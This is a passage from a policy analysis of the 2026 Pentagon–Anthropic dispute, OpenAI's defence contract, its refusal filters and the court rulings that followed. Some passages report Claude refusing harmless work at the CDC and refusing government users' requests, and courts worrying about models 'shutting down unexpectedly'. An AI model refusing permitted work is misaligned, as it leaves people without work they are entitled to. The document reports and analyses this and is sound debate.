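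If Amnesty is right that the strike was unlawful, an "all lawful uses" clause would have prohibited any part Claude played in it, and Anthropic's two special limits added no further restriction. The clause would not have saved anyone either, because the officers involved presumably believed they were acting lawfully.

The limit on surveillance is narrow too. It protects people in the United States, and Amodei explicitly supports lawful intelligence work abroad. When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, Smith stated a broader principle, that the company would not help with mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Anthropic could defend the difference by arguing that spying on foreigners does not weaken American voters' control of their own government. That argument will not satisfy anyone who thinks foreigners also have a right to privacy.

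### The end of Pentagon use

Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, though media reports that Toh and Mullins cited that month suggest the removal was incomplete. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April, according to news reports that the US District Court cited.

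It is hard to judge what the military lost. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong reason to present the change as a success. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is better evidence about the government's systems, which did not let the official build AI agents, than about the models.

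There is no public evidence that either limit ever stopped an operation. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses they ruled out. By their own accounts, then, both sides gave up a working arrangement mainly over what the Pentagon might do later and who would decide. The reported offer on purchased data is the main reason to think the surveillance limit might soon have mattered in practice.

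Anthropic could have done much more damage than it did. It was the Pentagon's only supplier of such a model for classified work when a war was starting, and it could have tried to withdraw support or refused to help the Pentagon switch to other suppliers. Instead it kept supplying Claude, so the Pentagon never faced anything like the Starlink outage around Kherson. Anthropic had at most a veto over two uses for the few months the Pentagon needed to switch.

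## OpenAI's agreement: inform the decision, keep some limits, refuse at the edge

Hours after President Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic, its rival OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that he would set the same limits as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also believes elected governments should have more power than company leaders.

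OpenAI has since published parts of the contract, a set of principles and a plan to help public oversight bodies. Together, these documents are the fullest current statement by an AI developer of the view that companies should advise governments but not veto their decisions. They only partly fit that view, because OpenAI kept technical control that Anthropic never had over Claude and lists uses it will refuse.

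### What the contract allows

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the agreement that let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI maintained that the deal still protected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of the models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

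The clause on autonomous weapons is weaker than the red line. It stops the models from controlling these weapons by themselves only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of the directive.

On surveillance, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information under the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities. "Private information" seemed to exclude data sold by brokers. After a public outcry, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March. Under it, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon "understands" this to rule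 out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

On paper, OpenAI had obtained a limit on purchased data, the issue over which the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had reportedly failed three days earlier. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the LawAI lawyer Charlie Bullock called the wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the earlier dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'", which would mean the Pentagon cared less about the limit than about who set it.

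Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, thinks the word "intentionally" may swallow the prohibition. Suppose a military unit asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and the answer includes profiles of 2,000 Americans. The unit could reply that it meant to study only the dealer. The clause also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the limit. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers from government and commercial databases as "surveillance", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

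### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI said its limits would survive if the government loosened the rules, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this wording would not preserve the limits, because courts apply the law in force when the parties carry out a contract, not when they sign it. They cite a railway that promised an injured couple free travel for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In a 1996 case about failing savings banks, the Court read a duty to comply with "applicable" regulations as covering future ones.

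These precedents are less decisive than they look. In the railway case, a new law prohibited what the contract had promised, whereas the worry here is that a new law or policy will permit more. That ruling doesn't prevent the Pentagon from promising to use a product for less than the law allows, as Anthropic asked it to do. The better argument is that contracts can include an explicit "freezing clause", and the text OpenAI published has none. The text does give the date of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons, not human control over them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Bullock thought the contract appeared to hold the Pentagon to current surveillance law, but not to its own weapons policy.

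### The safeguards that OpenAI runs

Altman said that if he could have only one, he would choose technical safeguards over documents, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. OpenAI's safeguards, which it calls a "safety stack", include classifiers, programs that screen each request and block those that seem to cross a red line. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users.

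| Protection | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Use must be lawful | Congress and the courts, though government lawyers interpret the law first | Government overseers or a leaker; OpenAI if its monitoring catches it |
| Human control of weapons where rules require it | The Pentagon, by rewriting its directive | Pentagon officials, perhaps OpenAI |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | Both parties; the Pentagon interprets "intentionally" | OpenAI, if it can see a request and recognise its purpose |
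| No use by intelligence agencies | Both parties, by a new agreement | OpenAI, if it can see who is using the service |
| Cloud only | Both parties | OpenAI, which would have to supply the model |
| Safety stack | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Both parties; the government also grants the clearances | OpenAI |

OpenAI has the most control over the technical protections and the least over the legal ones. It says it can see how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic could not do, and can adjust the safeguards at its own discretion. Tillipman (2026) suggests this control may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted would have.

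A filter that blocks a lawful request is in effect a veto, so OpenAI kept a stronger veto than Anthropic even though it speaks of deferring to elected government. The Pentagon had justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by the fear that the company might disable Claude in wartime, yet it chose a service that OpenAI could disable.

The strength of this veto is unclear because the published clauses do not settle whether "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion would prevail if a filter blocked something the law permits. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff on 27 February that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it refused. But Hegseth's January strategy called for models without usage constraints that might limit lawful military work. Days after the deal, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough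 that officials would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's veto therefore lasts only while officials prefer its models despite the restrictions.

OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. But a model in a data centre could pick targets and send them to a drone by radio or satellite, and American attack drones already used Starlink in the war with Iran. An enemy could jam the link, which would make such a weapon less reliable but not impossible. Restricting the models to the cloud therefore rules out only some autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's filters would have to block the rest.

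The cleared engineers have two jobs that may conflict. The Intercept reports that a contract document dated 27 February allows OpenAI to place them in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help staff use the system. They may be the first to notice misuse, but they are also there to make the product work for the customer. They also could not lawfully tell the public about classified operations. The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely.

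OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman objects that the misuse would already have happened by then, and that a supplier under an ordinary federal contract must usually keep working while it pursues a dispute. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, but it has not disclosed what type of contract it signed. Blocking a request beforehand is therefore much more useful to OpenAI than any right to respond afterwards.

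### Altman on elected government and going to jail

In a question session on X on 28 February, Altman wrote that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. He said he was "terrified of a world where AI companies act like they have more power", and would also be terrified if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He said OpenAI would switch off the tool if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not "because we disagree with a particular (legal military) decision".

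Altman was blunter with his staff on 3 March, telling them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The Pentagon wanted OpenAI's technical expertise, but not its opinion on whether a military action was wise. This is a narrower role than the Chicago scientists took in 1945, when they warned of the political consequences of bombing Japan. A company that accepts this role gives up advising on some questions as well as its veto, at least in private dealings with the Pentagon.

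In the same week, Altman said he would go to jail rather than obey an order he considered unconstitutional, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged OpenAI would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution".

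These statements are compatible if the Constitution takes precedence over the decisions of any one government. OpenAI would then carry out lawful decisions it thought unwise and refuse unconstitutional ones, much as military officers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. The willingness to go to jail also matters, because someone who refuses openly and accepts the punishment leaves the state able to enforce its laws. An owner who quietly cuts a service, as Musk reportedly did around Kherson, undermines that ability.

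But someone has to decide what is unconstitutional, and in Altman's answer the test is what he believes. Suppose Congress authorised the military to analyse purchased location data on every American, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. OpenAI could comply and break its pledge, or it could refuse, in which case Altman would be putting his own reading of the Constitution above that of Congress and the Court. That comes close to the company power he says terrifies him.

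Trusting the government on what is lawful would be just as awkward for OpenAI, because the company may only be trusting the executive branch's view of its own powers, as the telephone companies did in 2001. Promising to let a court decide, as Yahoo did, would fit Altman's view of democracy better than promising to follow his own belief. It would also commit him to obeying some rulings he thought wrong.

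Jail is an unlikely penalty for a contractor, because a supplier that declines a request usually breaks no law. It would become a possibility only if the government compelled OpenAI, for example under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened to do with Anthropic. The likelier penalty is being designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was. When a questioner asked Altman whether he worried that a dispute over legality might lead to that designation for OpenAI, he replied, "Yes, I am." He said OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

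### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published general principles for its work with national security and law enforcement agencies, and said they also covered its existing work for the Pentagon. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI writes that the role of companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The word "alone" leaves room for a company to share in making the decisions, which a pure adviser would not do.

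The principles themselves do both. OpenAI wrote that protecting people can involve hard choices about force and privacy, and that "those decisions belong to" governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. It then listed what it will not support for any partner:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgement and accountability
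- uses that evade legal obligations or oversight

If a partner repeatedly conflicts with the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

Much of this list only requires a government to follow its own rules. A company that refuses to help officials deceive an auditor or evade a court is protecting democratic control rather than overriding it. Legal uses are the harder cases. OpenAI claims the right to decline those too, as Anthropic did, though OpenAI's limits are looser.

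OpenAI's principles do not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". Against the drone swarm that Michael described, an officer could set the type of target, the area and the length of time, and the system could then choose and attack each drone. Anthropic's limit would have ruled this out unless the two sides agreed an exception. In February OpenAI had stated its red line more simply, as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the two versions are consistent, but a reader of the first would probably not have expected the second.

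The case of purchased location data on a city's residents is less clear. The principles rule out domestic collection and analysis that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so an agency with its lawyers' approval and some written rules could argue that its project is neither. They also rule out inferring sensitive traits, such as religion, and using them to disadvantage people. A database of who visits which mosque might therefore be allowed until officials used it against those people. The contract wording of 2 March is stricter because it covers deliberate tracking with purchased data, whether or not the tracking harms anyone.

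The principles also affect which governments OpenAI defers to. At an investor conference in March, Altman said government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* asked which government he meant, since OpenAI operates in most countries. OpenAI now gives the United States special status as its home jurisdiction and assesses other partners on their democratic governance, respect for rights and quality of oversight. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires a private company to judge which governments are accountable enough to deserve deference.

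OpenAI says it will apply the principles in a way similar to common law, with documented decisions building up into "case law". But common law judges are independent and publish their reasons. OpenAI writes, applies and can amend these rules itself, and it plans to share the precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows. That could make it hard for the Pentagon to predict the next refusal, and for the public to tell whether OpenAI had made an exception for a valuable customer.

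OpenAI's statements are also in tension over how much it can see. In February it said the design of the service would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. The July document accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. The two statements may describe different deployments, but outsiders would most want someone to check the highly sensitive work.

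### Helping the overseers

OpenAI's answer to that problem is to strengthen the democratic oversight bodies that have the right to investigate. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026), it promised these bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including the model's inputs and outputs. The institutions, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and the findings. OpenAI wrote that it does not oversee the government and should not.

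This part of OpenAI's approach best fits the idea of advising without a veto. It gives information to people the public has authorised to act on it. It could also help with a recurring weakness in the contract, which is that the user is often best placed to know about a breach but has the least reason to report it. For instance, if investigators had been able to reconstruct what AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, they would not have needed to rely on what a supplier happened to know.

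The plan has limits. Overseers who learn to inspect AI with OpenAI's tools may come to depend on the company whose models they are inspecting, although OpenAI says the tools will work with other developers' models where feasible. The sum is small for a company that reported more than $20 billion in revenue. A tool for reading records is useful only if the agency keeps the records and hands them over, and OpenAI cannot require the Pentagon to do either for an inspector.

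### Protests and the unpublished contract

Many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic before their company made its deal. Leo Gao, who works on alignment there, accused OpenAI of accepting "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Some customers called for a boycott, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had hurried to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry, and that OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

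The protests by employees and customers got the surveillance wording changed within three days, without any involvement from Congress. Tillipman objects to rewriting important rules on military surveillance through a chief executive's social media posts, even when the new rules are better.

Outsiders still cannot check most of the agreement. OpenAI has published selected clauses but has said that government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract because the system is classified. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, told one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Carson did not believe the exclusion of intelligence agencies was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clear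 up the doubts. Some employees and analysts proposed that independent lawyers read the full text and report to concerned staff, which might satisfy the secrecy rules if the lawyers had clearances.

Mulligan also made the company's assurances harder to trust. Asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, she answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". But a declassified government report from 2022 had described the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. If OpenAI's negotiators thought the practice was already illegal, they may not have seen in February why the contract needed to exclude it.

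### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September, documents released through a lawsuit raised doubts about the safety stack too. One version of OpenAI's contract described "Mission Models" for national security work that would "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number.

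OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that said it was not final and that the correct document would follow.

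The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed, since both parties deny it and a clerical mistake could explain the release. (The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The 27 February version of the contract keeps the heading of the disputed section, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it.

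It is also unclear what the phrase meant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It may have meant only fewer mistaken refusals, which any customer would want, since models sometimes refuse harmless work, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off". The difference is crucial to OpenAI's case because refusals are the one protection that the Pentagon cannot reinterpret or rewrite by itself. If OpenAI agreed to minimise them, it would be left with advice, a right to leave, and a contract that permits whatever the government considers lawful.

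## The courts: may a government punish a supplier for refusing?

In February Sam Altman said he worried that a dispute over legality could lead officials to designate OpenAI a supply chain risk. No court had yet decided whether they may do this to an American company because of its contract terms. Two courts have since ruled on Anthropic's case, and they disagree.

The case raises three questions. May a company refuse the government's terms? May the government stop buying from that company? May the government also shut the company out of other firms' government work, or punish it?

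Both sides accept that a company may refuse and that the government may then buy elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in California, wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon, criticised her judgment but agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". The courts disagree about whether the government may do more than buy elsewhere.

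Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where Lin sits, that the full set of measures against it could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026 alone.

### What the three laws allow

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic and threatened to use another to make it supply Claude.

In 2010 Congress passed what is now section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military systems open to attack. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to congressional committees which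 less intrusive measures he considered. The section doesn't let him ban a supplier from other agencies, or forbid military contractors from dealing with it in unrelated business.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies as well. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set out the Act's terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An agency head may bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts to reduce the risk that "any person" could sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response first, but may delay this if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit may review such an exclusion, so Anthropic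 had to sue in two courts over what was largely one decision.

Neither law lets officials order a supplier to remove limits from its product. Officials can still pressure a supplier by threatening to exclude it, as Hegseth did when he gave Anthropic a deadline. Reuters called the double designation unprecedented, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, says the 2018 Act is rarely used.

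The Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, lets the president require firms to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Presidents have used it to speed up weapons production and, in 2020, to get ventilators made. The rules under the Act generally let a company turn down an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were terms of this kind, and the Pentagon could have replied that terms negotiated with one customer are not regular ones. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide. No president is known to have used the Act to make a supplier remove the limits from its software.

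### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On 26 March 2026 Lin temporarily blocked President Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the designation under section 3252. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. It also removed the labels from Anthropic and cleared government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

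In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The most important claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

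Lin found much of her evidence in the government's own words. When Hegseth announced the designation, he complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in the supporting memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the two limits had been in the contracts for about two years, and during that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-level security clearance and praised its product. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

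The scale of the measures supported this reading. Soon after Trump's post, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the agency was dropping Claude. That decision had no obvious connection to protecting soldiers. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but he never withdrew the order.

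Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair procedure. Officials gave the company no chance to respond before they blacklisted it, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. A hearing could have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Michael repeated that claim in a court statement on 17 March and dropped it a week later.

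She found no legal basis for the section 3252 designation either. In her view, Congress had aimed the section at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the designation.

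The Pentagon's best reply was that ending Anthropic's own contract would not have stopped other firms from building Claude into what they sold. Claude had first reached the military that way, through Palantir. Lin answered that the memo never raised this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to address it. Her judgment left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

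### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 decision

The D.C. Circuit had taken a different view from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by the government technology site MeriTalk, the judges contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. For the next few months Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

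On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude, and they began with three pieces of evidence:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
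- A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work as needed.

All three concern limits that Anthropic sets before the Pentagon starts using a model. They don't depend on whether the company can interfere with Claude afterwards, and Lin had found that it can't. A model that has learned to refuse some requests could fail during an operation even if no one at Anthropic interferes with it. According to Reuters, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

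The risk is real, but there is little evidence that Claude posed an unusual one. The refusals that the government stressed in California came from the commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the version made for national security work. The Pentagon tests each new model on the kinds of tasks it plans to give the model. Before the ban, Amodei also told officials that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation that caused the dispute. In the majority's favour, testing can't cover every situation in a war, and officials need not wait for a failure before acting on a risk.

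At the hearing in May, Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. OpenAI's filters could also block a lawful request. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to OpenAI too, even though OpenAI has accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause.

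The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025 and acted against it only after Amodei refused the new term. Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (extract in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, reasoning that such rhetoric is seldom a good guide to whether an official act is legal. The majority also thought the procedure was fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them.

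### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about what the 2018 Act means. The trade association CCIA, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, summarises the dispute in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the Act covers only people with hostile intent. The majority replied that to "manipulate" a product can mean to operate or control it with skill, and that to "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On this reading, the Act concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

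Henderson thought Congress had meant to guard against "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She also pointed out that, under the majority's definition, a supplier willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon thinks unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product, so officials do not have to predict whether it will. Because she concluded that the Act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

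The wording gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in its list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious code, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the Act better. Congress would probably have mentioned contracts if it had wanted to let officials blacklist a company for the terms it openly requests.

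### Why the two courts disagreed

Differences between the laws explain part of the split. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", a narrower category than the 2018 Act's "any person", so a judge could consistently hold that Anthropic falls under the 2018 Act but not under section 3252. Lin also reviewed a much broader set of measures.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
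| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What creates the risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why officials acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
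| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |

The courts disagreed about speech and fair procedure even though both applied the same Constitution to events from the same few days. The wording of the laws therefore does not explain that disagreement.

Both courts relied on the timing. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's speech could not have caused the blacklisting, because the company had spoken out for years without any trouble. Lin reasoned the same way about the two limits, which had also been in place for years. But the Pentagon had demanded a new term in autumn 2025, and the argument over it became public early in 2026. In a statement on 26 February, the day before Hegseth announced the blacklisting, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticised the Pentagon's position. The dates alone therefore can't show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the blacklisting.

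Michael's memo lists both the restrictive terms and the hostile publicity as causes, so officials probably had mixed motives, and the burden of proof therefore matters a lot. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had stayed silent, and she found that it had not shown this. The majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the government's action, so it did not require that proof.

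The government also weakened its position by arguing inconsistently. In California it wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been blacklisted even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. That is hard to reconcile with the finding in Washington that Anthropic was excluded because it refused those terms.

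The courts also differed in how much they trusted officials. The majority held that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. Lin accepted that judges owe it some deference, but wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

For now, both rulings apply. Suppose a firm makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon and answers its customers' questions with a chatbot built on Claude. Lin's judgment allows it to keep both the chatbot and its military contract, but the D.C. Circuit's decision bars it from using Claude in its Pentagon work.

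### The outside briefs and the request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs from outside parties supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Former senior national security officials, former service secretaries, retired officers and former defence secretary Leon Panetta backed the company, as did 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, but neither company filed one. The support from former officials shows that some people who have run the armed forces don't see a supplier's limits as a threat to civilian control.

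Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. In the California case, they reported that the blacklisting had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared the same treatment. They have a commercial interest in keeping suppliers free to set terms, but they are well placed to know how contractors reacted.

Thayer filed the only brief for the Pentagon. In his statement on Lin's ruling, he argued that a supplier of a mission-critical tool creates uncertainty for commanders when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic. It is also a good reason to keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon, because commanders would face the same uncertainty there, but it does not justify banning Claude from a housing agency.

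On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

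The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before a different appeals court, which had put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

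### What the law leaves to ethics

Both courts hold that the First Amendment protects what Anthropic says about the safe use of AI. This protection matters to the view that companies should advise but not veto, which assumes a company can criticise a decision safely. If officials may treat criticism as a security threat, as Michael's memo did, a company that only gives advice is in danger too. The D.C. Circuit's decision protects advice in principle, but makes it easy for officials to claim they acted over a contract term rather than the criticism.

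The courts have not decided whether Anthropic was right to refuse. A company may legally turn down a contract for a bad reason, such as fear of embarrassment, or for a good one, such as knowing that its product will kill the wrong people. The motive matters a great deal in judging whether the refusal was justified, but if the majority's reading of the 2018 Act survives, it won't affect whether the Pentagon may exclude the supplier.

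The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of a new technology as Hegseth's responsibility. That view settles who may decide, much as Feaver's "right to be wrong" does for civilians and generals. It doesn't show that excluding Anthropic made soldiers safer or was a fair response to two limits that had never been known to stop an operation.

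The threat of exclusion also makes it harder to tell why other companies agree to the Pentagon's terms. A supplier may accept "all lawful uses" because it believes elected governments should decide, or because it can't afford to lose billions of dollars, even though it thinks the clause is dangerous. In the second case, the supplier isn't deferring to democratic authority, and the Pentagon may never hear its objections.

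## Congress and the public: what the rest of the democracy has said

Congress wrote the laws that the two courts read differently, and it could end their disagreement by amending them. It could also decide what the military may do with AI, instead of leaving that to Hegseth and his suppliers.

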